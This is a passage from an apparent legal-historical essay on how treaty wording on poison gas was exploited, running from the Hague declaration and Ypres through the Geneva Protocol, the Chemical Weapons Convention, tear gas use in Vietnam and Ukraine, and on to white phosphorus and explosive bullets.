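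The reprisal claim also fits poorly with Germany's other arguments. A government needs to plead reprisal only if its conduct would otherwise be illegal, and Germany maintained that a gas cloud was legal. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and doing so is not dishonest in itself. But Germany had to read "deleterious" broadly, so that French tear gas broke the declaration, and "projectiles" and "sole object" as narrowly as possible, so that German gas did not. A reader acting in good faith would be unlikely to adopt both readings. The plea does show, as Vec argues, that the Germans treated the rule as valid.

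### What the Allies said, and what they did at Loos

On 21 April 1915, before the chlorine attack, the War Office made the first British accusation, that German troops had broken the laws of civilised warfare by firing shells that gave off asphyxiating gas at Hill 60, near Ypres. After the attack, Field Marshal Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, reported that the new method was "contrary to engagements entered into by them at the Hague Convention". Lord Kitchener, the war minister, condemned it in the House of Lords on 18 May. None of them discussed whether a cylinder was a projectile. Sir John evidently took the Hague agreements to forbid poison gas however it was released, and Article 23(a) gave him a reasonable case.

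Other governments were quiet. Olivier Lepick, the leading historian of the French gas effort, told Vec that he knew of no official French protest, and the United States and the other neutrals did not protest either. The French government concentrated on getting its own gas. Newspapers also wrote little about it, partly because censors kept their own side's gas out of the news. Four newspapers in Austria-Hungary, for example, did not report their army's first gas release, and in October 1917 they celebrated the victory on the Isonzo front in Italy without mentioning the gas that had helped win it.

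Britain had to decide whether to use gas as Germany had. On 16 May 1915 the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London urged the government not to sink to the enemy's level. The army went ahead, and on 25 September, at Loos in northern France, it released about 140 tonnes of chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders. The wind was weak in places, and gas drifted back over the British trenches. More than 2,000 British soldiers became gas casualties, though few of them died.

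Britain had used the same gas and the same kind of cylinders as Germany, so it could have copied the German excuse about "projectiles". But that would have meant admitting that the attack on Ypres was lawful too. The Allies instead called their gas a reprisal. This claim had a much better factual basis than Germany's, because the Allies were answering a large and undisputed attack five months earlier. But a reprisal is supposed to bring the enemy back to the rule, and there is little sign that the Allies offered to stop if Germany did. They kept increasing production and adding new gases for three years. France released its first gas cloud near Reims on 25 February 1916.

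### The shells of 1916

Gas masks changed the kind of gas that armies wanted. Against men without masks, an irritant was good enough, because a trace of it would drive them out of their trenches. Once soldiers had masks, they put them on at the first sting. Haber explained that a useful gas now had to get through the filter or be so unobtrusive that soldiers masked too late. The second was easier to achieve, and it favoured highly poisonous gases with little smell or sting. Armies therefore began using gas to kill men rather than just to drive them away.

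Phosgene suited this purpose best. It causes little irritation at first, and its score of 450 on Haber's scale means it was more than sixteen times as poisonous as chlorine. German troops mounted the first phosgene attack, a cloud release near Ypres, on 19 December 1915. In February 1916 the French army fired phosgene shells near Verdun. Germany followed with Green Cross shells, named after the mark on the casing. They held diphosgene, a closely related liquid that scored 500. On the night of 22 June, before an assault at Verdun, German guns fired more than 100,000 of them.

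Haber told the Reichstag committee that these French and German shells had no splinter effect and that their sole purpose was to spread lethal gas, which was almost exactly the wording of the 1899 declaration. The declaration was still in force, and phosgene was certainly "asphyxiating". Nobody could argue that the gas came from a cylinder instead of a projectile, or that the shells had a second purpose. The loophole had mattered for lethal gas for about ten months, from Ypres to Verdun. It had covered German gas weapons for sixteen months, counting from Neuve-Chapelle.

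Even that account is too favorable to Germany. Haber mentioned, to avoid misunderstandings, that the German army had used gas mines in 1915, which were bombs fired from trench mortars with only a small charge to break the casing. They were projectiles whose only function was to spread gas, so they fell outside the ban only if their contents were too mild to be "deleterious". Officials planned to use them regularly. At a meeting in Düsseldorf six days after the chlorine attack, they put the weekly requirement at 525 heavy and 1,050 medium gas mines.

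Reprisal was the only excuse left for the shells of 1916. France could point to the chlorine attack at Ypres, and Germany could point to the French phosgene shells, which had come before its own. Germany's claim seemed stronger than the one it had made the year before, but it fails if the French shells were a lawful reprisal for Ypres, since a state cannot take reprisals against a lawful reprisal. The legality of the 1916 shells therefore depended on whether the chlorine attack had broken the law. That depended on Article 23(a), because the declaration did not cover gas released from cylinders.

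Both the French and the German armies had by now put gas in shells without any significant explosive charge. Germany later went back to shells that combined gas with explosive, and Haber said it did so for technical reasons, not legal ones. He concluded that the declaration had been badly conceived, because it made the legality of a gas shell depend on a technical side issue, whether the shell also produced splinters. He was right about that, but the remedy for a badly drawn ban on gas shells is a wider ban, and Haber was using the flaw to defend the use of gas.

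Britain meanwhile developed the gas projector, a simple tube that threw a single gas bomb. Crews set out thousands of them and fired them together electrically, forming a dense cloud over a small target with almost no warning. These bombs were also projectiles, and by then Britain's defence that it was using gas in reprisal had to cover them as well.

### Mustard gas

Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, three months after the American entry into the war had released all the parties from the declaration. Its use therefore did not violate the declaration, and critics had to rely on the older ban on poison and the rule against needless suffering.

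German guns fired the first mustard gas shells near Ypres on the night of 12 July 1917. The British noticed that the shells burst with an odd plop. Harold Hartley, a British chemist and gas officer, had unexploded shells opened, and his colleagues identified the contents by 16 July. Despite its name, mustard gas is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly. It blisters skin, so a mask alone does not protect against it. Soldiers carried it on their uniforms into their shelters, where the warmth turned it to vapour. British forces counted about 20,000 gas casualties from April 1915 to July 1917 and over 160,000 in the next sixteen months.

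According to a biographer, Haber had advised against using mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year, since the Allies would eventually make their own, which they did in 1918. After the war, Strupp and Kunz argued that spreading gas was never a shell's real purpose, partly to defend Germany's mustard gas shells, known as Yellow Cross. They could instead have pointed to the American entry into the war, because the 1899 Hague declaration on gas shells stopped binding the belligerents once a country that was not a party to it joined the fighting.

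In 1917 Germany also introduced Blue Cross shells, which contained arsenic compounds that passed through the mask filters of the time. The compounds made soldiers cough and retch until they tore off their masks, and German gunners then fired phosgene or mustard gas at them. This tactic weakened the case for exempting irritants from a gas ban, because it used an irritant that might be harmless by itself to help kill soldiers.

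According to Haber, more than a quarter of German artillery shells contained gas by the end of the war. A later estimate puts the German share at about half by the Armistice, compared with 35 per cent for France, 25 for Britain and 20 for the United States. Casualty totals are also uncertain. Jones estimates half a million victims of chemical warfare. In a 1937 book, the American officer Augustin Prentiss counted 1.3 million injured and about 90,000 killed, which means about one gas casualty in fifteen died. Much of the gap between the two totals comes from Russia, whose records were poor.

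Haber preferred an American figure from Benedict Crowell, the US assistant secretary of war, who reported that gas caused 20 to 30 per cent of American battle casualties in 1918, but that only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died where troops had masks. Crowell concluded that gas could be one of the most humane weapons, much as Captain Mahan had suggested in 1899. The low death rate is real, but it owed a great deal to masks, so it is weak evidence of what gas does to people without them.

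### The legal argument after the fact

On 6 February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring states to give up gas, which it regarded as illegal, and proposed an agreement to that effect. This was the only formal protest that drew replies from the governments, but both sides kept using gas. The Allies replied that their own use was a reprisal, thereby accepting that gas was unlawful and blaming Germany for the first breach.

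The same year, the German jurist Josef Kohler argued instead that both sides had cancelled the prohibitions by using gas. The Reichstag committee adopted a version of this argument. It found that no government had objected to the conduct of the gas war, and inferred that both sides had silently agreed to treat the Hague rules as obsolete. As a fallback, it added that France had committed the first obvious breach and that Germany had merely retaliated.

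The record contradicts the claim of a silent agreement. Sir John French and Kitchener accused Germany of breaking the rules within weeks of Ypres. Both sides also repeatedly called their own conduct a reprisal, which they would not have needed to do if they thought the rule no longer applied. Their shared practice did not show agreement about the law, because each side was accusing the other of a crime. The fallback argument was also weak, because it depended on the same French grenades, which Haber could not establish were at the front before March 1915.

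German writers also argued that the war had put Germany in a state of emergency and that gas caused no unnecessary suffering. Vec found no German publication from these years that called the use of gas illegal. He found more varied views among Allied lawyers. One French writer held that poison gas was unlawful in itself but that the Allies could justify theirs as a reprisal. Lawrence thought Germany had broken the Hague Regulations by using chlorine, but he would have judged some other gases less harshly.

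The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allied governments made Germany sign in 1919, barred Germany from making or importing poison gas. Article 171 gave as the reason that the use of gas was already prohibited ("being prohibited"), treating a disputed point as settled fact.

Albrecht Mendelssohn Bartholdy was one of the few German jurists who dissented. In a 1927 essay he criticised Haber and rejected the claim that the German gas attacks had been a reprisal. He also admitted that the ambiguities in the Hague rules had left many loopholes.

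## Is tear gas a banned gas? The dispute from 1925 to the war in Ukraine

Diplomats had already written a successor to the gas declaration by the time Mendelssohn Bartholdy criticised the Hague rules. On 17 June 1925 a conference in Geneva on the arms trade adopted a one-page protocol. The English text of the *Protocol for the Prohibition* (1925) bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of "analogous liquids", materials and devices. It also bans bacteriological warfare. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) counted 146 parties a century later.

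The new wording closed the loopholes that Germany had used. It does not mention projectiles, so it covers gas released from cylinders. It has no "sole object" clause, so it covers gas shells even if they also scatter splinters. Mustard gas, an oily liquid, is covered at least by the phrase "analogous liquids". The parties still made their promises only to one another, and many reserved the right to use gas if it was used against them. The drafters also left it unclear whether the ban covered tear gas, the first gas that either side had used in the First World War.

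### "Other" and "similaires"

The Protocol's English and French texts are equally authoritative, but where the English says "other gases", the French says "similaires" (similar). Read literally, "other gases" covers every gas, including tear gas, while "similaires" covers only gases that resemble the suffocating and poisonous kinds. A lawyer can argue that a gas whose victims recover within hours does not resemble phosgene. That argument isn't conclusive even under the French text, because tear gas and phosgene are alike in attacking the body chemically.

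The English text may also be narrower than it looks. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. In 1931, for example, the US Supreme Court held that an aircraft was not an "other self-propelled vehicle" under a law that listed cars, trucks and motorcycles before that phrase. In *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (1969), George Bunn, a former general counsel of the US government's disarmament agency, applied this principle to the Protocol. He thought that "other" gases had to be harmful in a way comparable to the two named kinds, and that the word certainly covered mustard gas, which the experts of the day called neither asphyxiating nor poisonous.

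But the experts he relied on, who advised the League of Nations in 1924, put mustard gas in a class of "irritant" agents along with tear gas and sneezing gas. If "other" was meant to cover that class, it also covered tear gas. One of the experts, the French professor André Mayer, also warned against classifying gases by the severity of their symptoms, because tear gases can also kill in large quantities.

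The mismatch between the languages seems to have been an accident. In 1919 a commission of military experts proposed that the Treaty of Versailles forbid Germany "asphyxiating, poisonous or similar gases". A drafting committee changed "similar" to "other" in the English and kept "similaires" in the French. Bunn found no record that anyone discussed the change. American delegates copied the phrase into a 1922 Washington treaty, which never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. In 1925 they brought the phrase to Geneva.

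An advisory committee to the American delegation in Washington wanted to prohibit gases "whether toxic or nontoxic". The Navy's General Board, which mentioned tear gas by name, doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between gases that kill and gases that temporarily disable. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, did not put the committee's resolution to the conference. Nobody mentioned tear gas on the record in Geneva three years later. Bunn inferred that delegates who meant to ban a gas that police forces were using to avoid killing people would have said so. That is a fair point, but armies had fired tear gas at one another for years, and delegates who meant to leave them free to do it again could also have been expected to say so.

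### The British question of 1930

In 1913 the British government thought that the 1899 declaration allowed tear gas, although using it would be contrary to the declaration's spirit. By 1930 it wanted a firm rule. On 18 November it sent a memorandum to the commission preparing the League's disarmament conference. In it, the government called the difference between the two texts a serious ambiguity, took the view that the Protocol prohibited tear gas, and asked whether others agreed. Six days later a member of parliament told the House of Commons that the Protocol did not prohibit tear gas. Arthur Henderson, the foreign secretary, replied that the member was "under a misapprehension" (Hansard, 1930).

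France answered that the two texts meant the same thing and that tear gas was prohibited in war, even if police used it. The reply carried some weight, since the French text had the narrower word. Ten more governments agreed, including the Soviet Union, Italy, Japan and China, some because they saw no workable way to distinguish lethal gases from others. Fourteen of the 27 governments taking part did not answer. Only the United States disagreed openly. Its delegate said that governments used such agents on their own people because the agents were more humane than the alternatives, and he doubted that governments would give them up in war.

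The commission declined to rule. Hugh Dalton, a junior foreign minister, told the Commons the following February that the commission had advised governments to study the ambiguity carefully (Hansard, *Gas Protocol*). This was still the best chance anyone had to settle the meaning by agreement. The United States was not a party because opponents in the Senate, helped by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry, had blocked the treaty in 1926. No party to the Protocol openly contested the British reading, so those that stayed silent had a weak claim to a different meaning forty years later.

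The disarmament conference nearly settled the question. *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a memorandum on the talks, reports that in 1932 a special committee, which included an American general, unanimously favoured banning harmful substances in war and listed "lachrymatory" (tear-producing) ones by name. In January 1933 the American delegate said there was "no question" of using tear gas in war, but that his country wanted to keep it for the police. A British draft convention included the ban, but the conference failed, leaving the Protocol's wording as the only rule. Bunn cautioned that these talks concerned a future treaty and did not interpret the existing one. But they show that American officials were ready to accept, on paper, almost the same terms that states agreed to sixty years later, which banned tear gas in war but let police use it.

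### CS in Vietnam

The tear gas CS is named after Ben Corson and Roger Stoughton, the American chemists who first made it in 1928. It causes burning eyes, coughing and a tight chest within seconds, and most people recover soon after reaching fresh air. American, South Vietnamese and Australian forces used CS and other tear gases in Vietnam. Bunn noted that their opponents also used tear gas, but not first.

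The United States presented the gas as a way to spare lives. In 1966 its representative at the United Nations argued that the Protocol dealt with gases like mustard and phosgene, and that it would be unreasonable to forbid using gases "for humanitarian purposes" when governments used them against their own rioters. Tear gas was sometimes the more humane choice, as when villagers and fighters were hiding together in a cave and the alternative was a grenade. But troops also used CS to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where gunfire, shells or bombs could kill them. By the end of the 1960s the United States had bought thousands of tonnes of CS for the war.

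The German T-shell of January 1915 was meant to drive soldiers out of cover. A gas used this way should not be judged by its toxicity alone, because a soldier forced out of his bunker during a bombardment may be killed by shell splinters without inhaling a harmful dose. Police normally use tear gas to disperse a crowd, without shelling the people who flee. Police use also does not show that a weapon is lawful in war, since many police forces use expanding bullets, which another of the 1899 declarations bans in war.

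Bunn made a better case for the American position. Limiting the exemption to agents that governments commonly use on rioters was "at least reasonably precise", he wrote, and would probably allow only the common tear gases, CN and CS. He accepted that the risk of escalation to worse gases was still a critical problem. That rule is clear about which chemicals an army may use, but it doesn't limit how the army may use them.

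Hungary, a Soviet ally, accused the United States of violating the Protocol. According to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the General Assembly avoided the issue in 1966 by calling on all states to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives". It took a side in Resolution 2603 A, of 16 December 1969, which declared that the rules embodied in the Protocol forbade the use in international armed conflicts of any chemical agents chosen for their "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". The resolution passed by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

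General Assembly resolutions like this one do not bind states, but they are evidence of what states take the law to be. The 80 votes are good evidence of a wide ban. The abstentions weaken that evidence because they included Britain and France, the two governments that had argued hardest for the wide reading in 1930. Their reluctance to condemn an ally suggests that the norm had weakened since then.

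### Britain changes its mind

On 2 February 1970 Michael Stewart, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that the government still held its 1930 view but that CS was outside the Protocol. He said CS was a modern "smoke" and, unlike the tear gases of 1930, was not harmful to people except in wholly exceptional circumstances. The police in Northern Ireland had begun using it six months earlier.

Stewart was right that CS is less toxic than the older tear gases. The word "smoke" was also a shrewd choice, because Henderson had told parliament in 1930 that smoke screens without poisonous elements were not covered. But the smoke from a CS grenade is meant to hurt soldiers, not hide them. Lower toxicity also does not answer the argument made in 1930. Governments wanted to include tear gas because a ban that allows some gases is hard to police on a battlefield, where a soldier who sees a cloud coming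 cannot tell what is in it.

The United States joined the Protocol in 1975 without accepting that it covered tear gas. In Executive Order 11850, issued on 8 April that year, President Ford renounced, "as a matter of national policy", the first use of riot control agents in war, except in defensive ways to save lives. Its examples of permitted uses were controlling rioting prisoners of war, responding when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack, rescuing downed aircrew in remote areas, and protecting convoys behind the front. The president must approve each use in advance. The order rules out most of what American forces had done with CS in Vietnam. Because it is policy and not law, a later president can rewrite it without breaking a treaty.

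### "A method of warfare"

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its negotiators made the legality of tear gas depend on where and why it is used, rather than on whether it resembles poison gas. The Convention allows toxic chemicals only for certain purposes, one of which is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". In Article I(5), member states also promise "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare", so a CS grenade that police may lawfully use against rioters is illegal as a weapon in trench fighting.

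The Convention also defines a riot control agent as any chemical not listed in its schedules (the lists of chemicals subject to inspection) that can rapidly cause sensory irritation or disabling physical effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Because the definition depends on what a chemical can do, a government cannot make a nerve agent qualify by calling it tear gas.

The negotiators did not define "method of warfare". The phrase clearly covers using tear gas to flush soldiers out of a bunker in order to shoot them. It is less clear whether it covers using the gas to rescue a pilot from an angry crowd or to control a prison camp riot, and the United States has kept its own interpretation. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that American forces could still use riot control agents in certain operations, including some peacekeeping,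 and that the government would not change the executive order. Arms Control Law noted in 2020 that the country still saw military roles for irritants. This gap matters, but it is small compared with the Protocol's ambiguity, which extended beyond the edges of war to the battlefield itself.

The law-enforcement clause turned out to have the more dangerous gap. On 23 October 2002 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside and demanded that Russia withdraw from Chechnya. Three days later Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building, stormed it and killed the hostage-takers. The aerosol killed at least 125 hostages. The health minister said it was based on fentanyl, an opioid that anaesthetists use, and British scientists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

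An opioid that stops people breathing isn't a riot control agent, because its effects do not reliably pass when exposure ends. But the Convention permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which implies that other kinds of law enforcement may use other chemicals. Some countries execute prisoners by lethal injection, so an exception for tear gas alone would have been too narrow for them. The Convention does require that the type and quantity of a chemical suit the permitted purpose, and a dose that kills about one hostage in seven is hard to reconcile with rescuing them. Still, the hostage-takers had threatened to blow up the building, and few governments wanted to pursue the matter. None brought a formal complaint under the Convention.

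The parties addressed the gap nineteen years later, on 1 December 2021, when they decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The decision covers releasing such a drug as an aerosol, as in the theatre siege, but not delivering it by dart. Its legal weight is also open to question, because Russia can argue that it never agreed to this interpretation.

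### Grenades from drones

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Convention. In May 2023 a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed that his men had dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. His claim was an early public sign that Russian troops were using irritants.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, has since sent teams to Ukraine at Kyiv's request and published three reports on five incidents. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. OPCW (2025) found it in every grenade collected from dugouts after three incidents in October 2024. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covered a small drone that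 Ukrainian border guards shot down near the village of Mariivka on 28 February 2025 as it flew towards their dugout. Investigators recovered two burned-out grenades with the wreck, and the laboratories again found CS. The team also interviewed six people and checked the time stamps on their videos and messages.

None of the reports names a culprit. They refer to "the opposing troops" because the teams' mandate did not include establishing where the grenades came from, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* pointed out.

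Ukraine itself attributed the first of the five incidents to Russia in an investigation in November 2026. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives the details. On 20 September 2024 a commercial Mavic 3 drone dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade on a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW's staff found that the Ukrainians had handled their evidence in line with the organisation's own standards, but this finding does not endorse Ukraine's conclusion. Two days after the report came out, Ukrainian prosecutors named Colonel Petr Popov, who commands a Russian air assault regiment, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades on the border guards' positions between September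 2024 and January 2025.

*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication from a defunct channel. This would be a serious objection if the video were the only evidence, but CS was certainly present, the grenade was Russian-made, and a Russian officer had boasted of the same tactic a year earlier. The main alternative, that Ukrainian guards staged attacks on their own positions over several months, is much harder to believe.

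It is less certain how often Russia has used tear gas in Ukraine than that it has used it. Ukraine counts about 14,000 incidents since 2022, with troops needing medical care in some 3,000 of them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Outside laboratories have tested samples from five of these incidents. Ukraine also conceded in a statement to the OPCW (2025) that most of the recorded cases involved munitions of unspecified types. The true number of CS attacks could be well below 14,000 and still be in the thousands.

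There is little doubt that the gas is meant to expose soldiers to fire. *Statement by the delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, described drones dropping gas grenades to force soldiers out of their shelters. A Reuters report carried in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) cited Western intelligence findings that Russian forces then fired on the men who came out. The same tactic was used in Vietnam, with helicopters instead of drones, and it is a very clear case of using gas as a "method of warfare".

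Chloropicrin is a more serious matter than tear gas because it is on one of the Convention's schedules, so it cannot count as a riot control agent. It was used as a choking agent in the First World War, and farmers use it to fumigate soil. The US State Department accused Russia in May 2024 of using it against Ukrainian troops, and the Dutch and German intelligence services did the same in July 2025. The Kremlin denied the American charge. Russia has accused Ukraine of attacks with chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to a Russian state media report (Aleshin 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). Ukraine denies breaking the Convention.

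Neither side has backed its charge with public laboratory evidence comparable to the evidence for CS. The OPCW's published results include CS but not chloropicrin. Chloropicrin could still have been used, since it evaporates readily and the samples came from a short stretch of one front. The Western accusation is more credible than the Russian one, because several governments have made it and it fits a pattern of gas use that the OPCW's findings support, but it still depends mainly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

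### Eroded or held?

If Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, compliance with the ban on tear gas in war has collapsed on one front. Yet the expectation that armies should not use it looks stronger than in 1969. Britain abstained then and exempted CS a few weeks later, but on 25 November 2026 it joined 33 other countries and the European Union in calling on Russia to stop using riot control agents as a method of warfare. (Vivdych counts 35 countries.) The United States once defended using CS to drive people out of bunkers, but in 2024 it imposed sanctions partly over Russia's use of riot control agents. It is easier to condemn an adversary than an ally, however, and most of the OPCW's 193 members did not sign the November statement.

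American officials in the 1960s admitted using tear gas in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it, whereas Russian officials deny using it in Ukraine. They have little choice, because Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot credibly be read to allow dropping a tear gas grenade into a trench. By denying it, they implicitly accept the rule, so the clearer drafting did achieve something. But it has not made Russian troops stop. A commander has boasted on the record about using tear gas and soldiers have posted footage of it, so they evidently don't expect their own side to punish them.

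Loose wording explains only part of this history. The word "similaires" gave the United States and Britain a legal argument they could make in public, and their use of it divided governments that had been close to consensus in 1930. But American forces in Vietnam did not go on from CS to lethal gas. Iraq did so in its war with Iran, moving from tear gas in 1982 to mustard gas in 1983, and other governments, many of which preferred Iraq to win, protested only weakly. Iraq might have argued that the Protocol permitted tear gas, but no reading of it allowed mustard gas.

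Russia's denials are effective as long as no international body has formally contradicted them. The OPCW has a team that identifies perpetrators, but member states created the team in 2018 to deal with Syria. The 34 countries asked for the organisation's mechanisms to identify those responsible in Ukraine as well.

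## How later treaties tried to close the gap

The 1899 gas declaration had two loopholes. It covered only "projectiles", which left out gas released from cylinders, and only those whose "sole object" was to spread gas, which exempted shells with a second purpose. In other weapons treaties, states have tried to define their targets more precisely, using weights, permitted purposes, design and conditional exceptions. One of these attempts predates the 1899 declaration by about thirty years.

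### A weight limit for explosive bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, the Russians had modified it to explode on hitting something soft, such as a human body. Russia then invited other governments to renounce such bullets, and in December 1868 they signed a declaration in St Petersburg. They agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that was explosive or filled with fulminating or inflammable substances.

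In the preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, reproduced by the ICRC, the signatories wrote of fixing the "technical limits" at which military need should yield to humanity. A rifle bullet of the time weighed 30 or 40 grams and the lightest explosive artillery shell about 400, so the weight limit, which an officer could check with scales, separated weapons aimed at one man from weapons aimed at a group.

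The 400-gram minimum for explosive projectiles worked only while armies had no weapons between rifles and artillery. Hotchkiss was soon selling a light gun whose 37-millimetre shell weighed about 450 grams, just above the limit. Airmen in the First World War fired explosive bullets at balloons and aeroplanes, and later fighter aircraft carried cannon with explosive shells of about 100 grams.

The hardest case today is the infantry grenade launcher. Its standard 40-millimetre round weighs about 230 grams, and soldiers fire it at people. Read literally, the 1868 declaration forbids parties to use it against one another, but governments don't read it that way, and the parties' later practice helps determine what a treaty means. The declaration is now roughly a ban on bullets that explode inside the body. Finabel (2026), a Brussels organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies,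 still lists it as one of two treaties that specifically regulate bullets. Few people regret the narrower reading, because it still bans the bullets the declaration was originally meant to stop.

The signatories reserved the right to reach a new understanding whenever someone drew up a precise proposal to deal with future improvements in weapons, but nobody has used that clause to revise the 400-gram threshold.

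### A ban on everything except permitted purposes

Under the 1899 declaration, a shell was lawful unless spreading gas was its only purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses this by defining all toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception, in Article II of the text that the OPCW publishes, applies only as long as the chemicals' "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

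The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. The definition also covers chemicals, munitions and equipment "together or separately", so a state cannot claim to own no chemical weapons by storing the agent and the empty shells in separate depots.

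Chlorine is a good test of the Convention's definition, because waterworks and factories use it and the Convention's schedules do not list it. During the Syrian civil war, helicopters dropped cylinders of it on towns. The OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force carried out one such attack at Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people. Syria denied the attack. It could not have relied on Germany's defence of Ypres, that the gas came from cylinders rather than shells, because the Convention covers both.

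The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Russia denied responsibility. No Novichok was on the schedules at the time, but the schedules only determine which chemicals inspectors monitor, so the omission did not make the agent legal. The parties added Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

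The criterion's weakness is that it depends on intention. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful until an officer sets it aside for an attack, and an inspector cannot see the officer's plan. The reference to types and quantities helps with sarin, because no medical use requires a tonne of it, but it helps much less with chlorine, because a large stock looks normal. The criterion is therefore more useful for judging an attack afterwards than for preventing one. But by July 2023 the parties had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, which no earlier gas treaty had required.

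### "Primarily designed": white phosphorus

CCW Protocol III, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. The word "primarily" partly fixes the 1899 defect, because a fire bomb that also throws splinters is still covered if fire is its main function. But the protocol expressly excludes munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects and lists smoke munitions as an example, so white phosphorus smoke shells fall outside it however they are used.

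Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn*, written with a Harvard law clinic, calls the protocol's exclusion of phosphorus a loophole. It also notes that some of the states behind the protocol objected to the exclusion because of the burns phosphorus causes. The negotiators therefore knew what they were excluding, and for smokescreens the exclusion looks like a deliberate limit. "Loophole" fits better when gunners fire phosphorus to burn people, a use that few of the drafters can have meant to protect. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons*, some governments, including the United States, think the protocol does not apply even then. The wording favours their reading, because "designed" refers to the people who made the shell and not to those who fired it.

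Human Rights Watch has documented the use of white phosphorus in at least eight armed conflicts. On 3 March 2026 Israeli forces fired at least two phosphorus shells over homes in Yohmor, in southern Lebanon. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at TU Delft, verified 22 incidents in the region between March and May, involving 33 munitions. His archive lists 286 bursts since October 2023, though Human Rights Watch has not independently checked the strikes from 2023 and 2024. A shell that bursts in the air scatters burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across.

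Closing the loophole would not have changed Israel's legal position. Israel is not a party to Protocol III, although Lebanon is, as Kurdistan24's *HRW Says Israel Used White Phosphorus Over Residential Area in Southern Lebanon* noted. Israel also fired the shells from artillery, and the protocol is much stricter about incendiaries dropped from aircraft, a distinction that Norwegian People's Aid traces to the napalm bombing of Vietnam. Human Rights Watch instead relies on the general rule of distinction, which binds every state, and argues that burning wedges scattered over a town cannot be aimed only at soldiers. It also points to the M150, an Israeli-made smoke shell that poses less risk, which weakens any claim that the army needed phosphorus to hide its troops.

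White phosphorus normally falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention too, because armies use it to burn or make smoke rather than to poison. Its use against bunkers is harder to classify. Troops have fired phosphorus into fortifications to drive people out and then shot or shelled them, as American troops did with CS in Vietnam. If the choking smoke is what drives them out, the attack depends on the chemical's toxic effect, and the Convention arguably forbids it. But fire and fear also drive people out, so an outsider could rarely prove which effect the commander wanted.

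Panama proposed in 2021 that Protocol III's definition of incendiary weapons should depend on a weapon's effects on people, whatever its purpose. That would cover phosphorus, but without careful limits it would also cover tracer bullets and many ordinary shells that start fires. Debate might produce a workable version, but the CCW's parties have barely discussed the issue. Protocol III had its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, until Russia blocked the item's renewal. At least 27 parties have called for dedicated discussions since 2021.

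Human Rights Watch also appeals to the Martens Clause, which leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Some lawyers treat humanity and conscience as binding standards, while others read the clause as a reminder that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Human Rights Watch cautiously uses the clause mainly as a guide to which weapons need new law. History supports that caution, since the clause first appeared in the 1899 land-war convention, adopted alongside the gas declaration, and did not prevent the chlorine attack at Ypres.

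### "One of their combat functions": blinding lasers

When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that governments declare the use of lasers against people illegal, most officials thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how that changed. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the ICRC, which campaigned for the ban.

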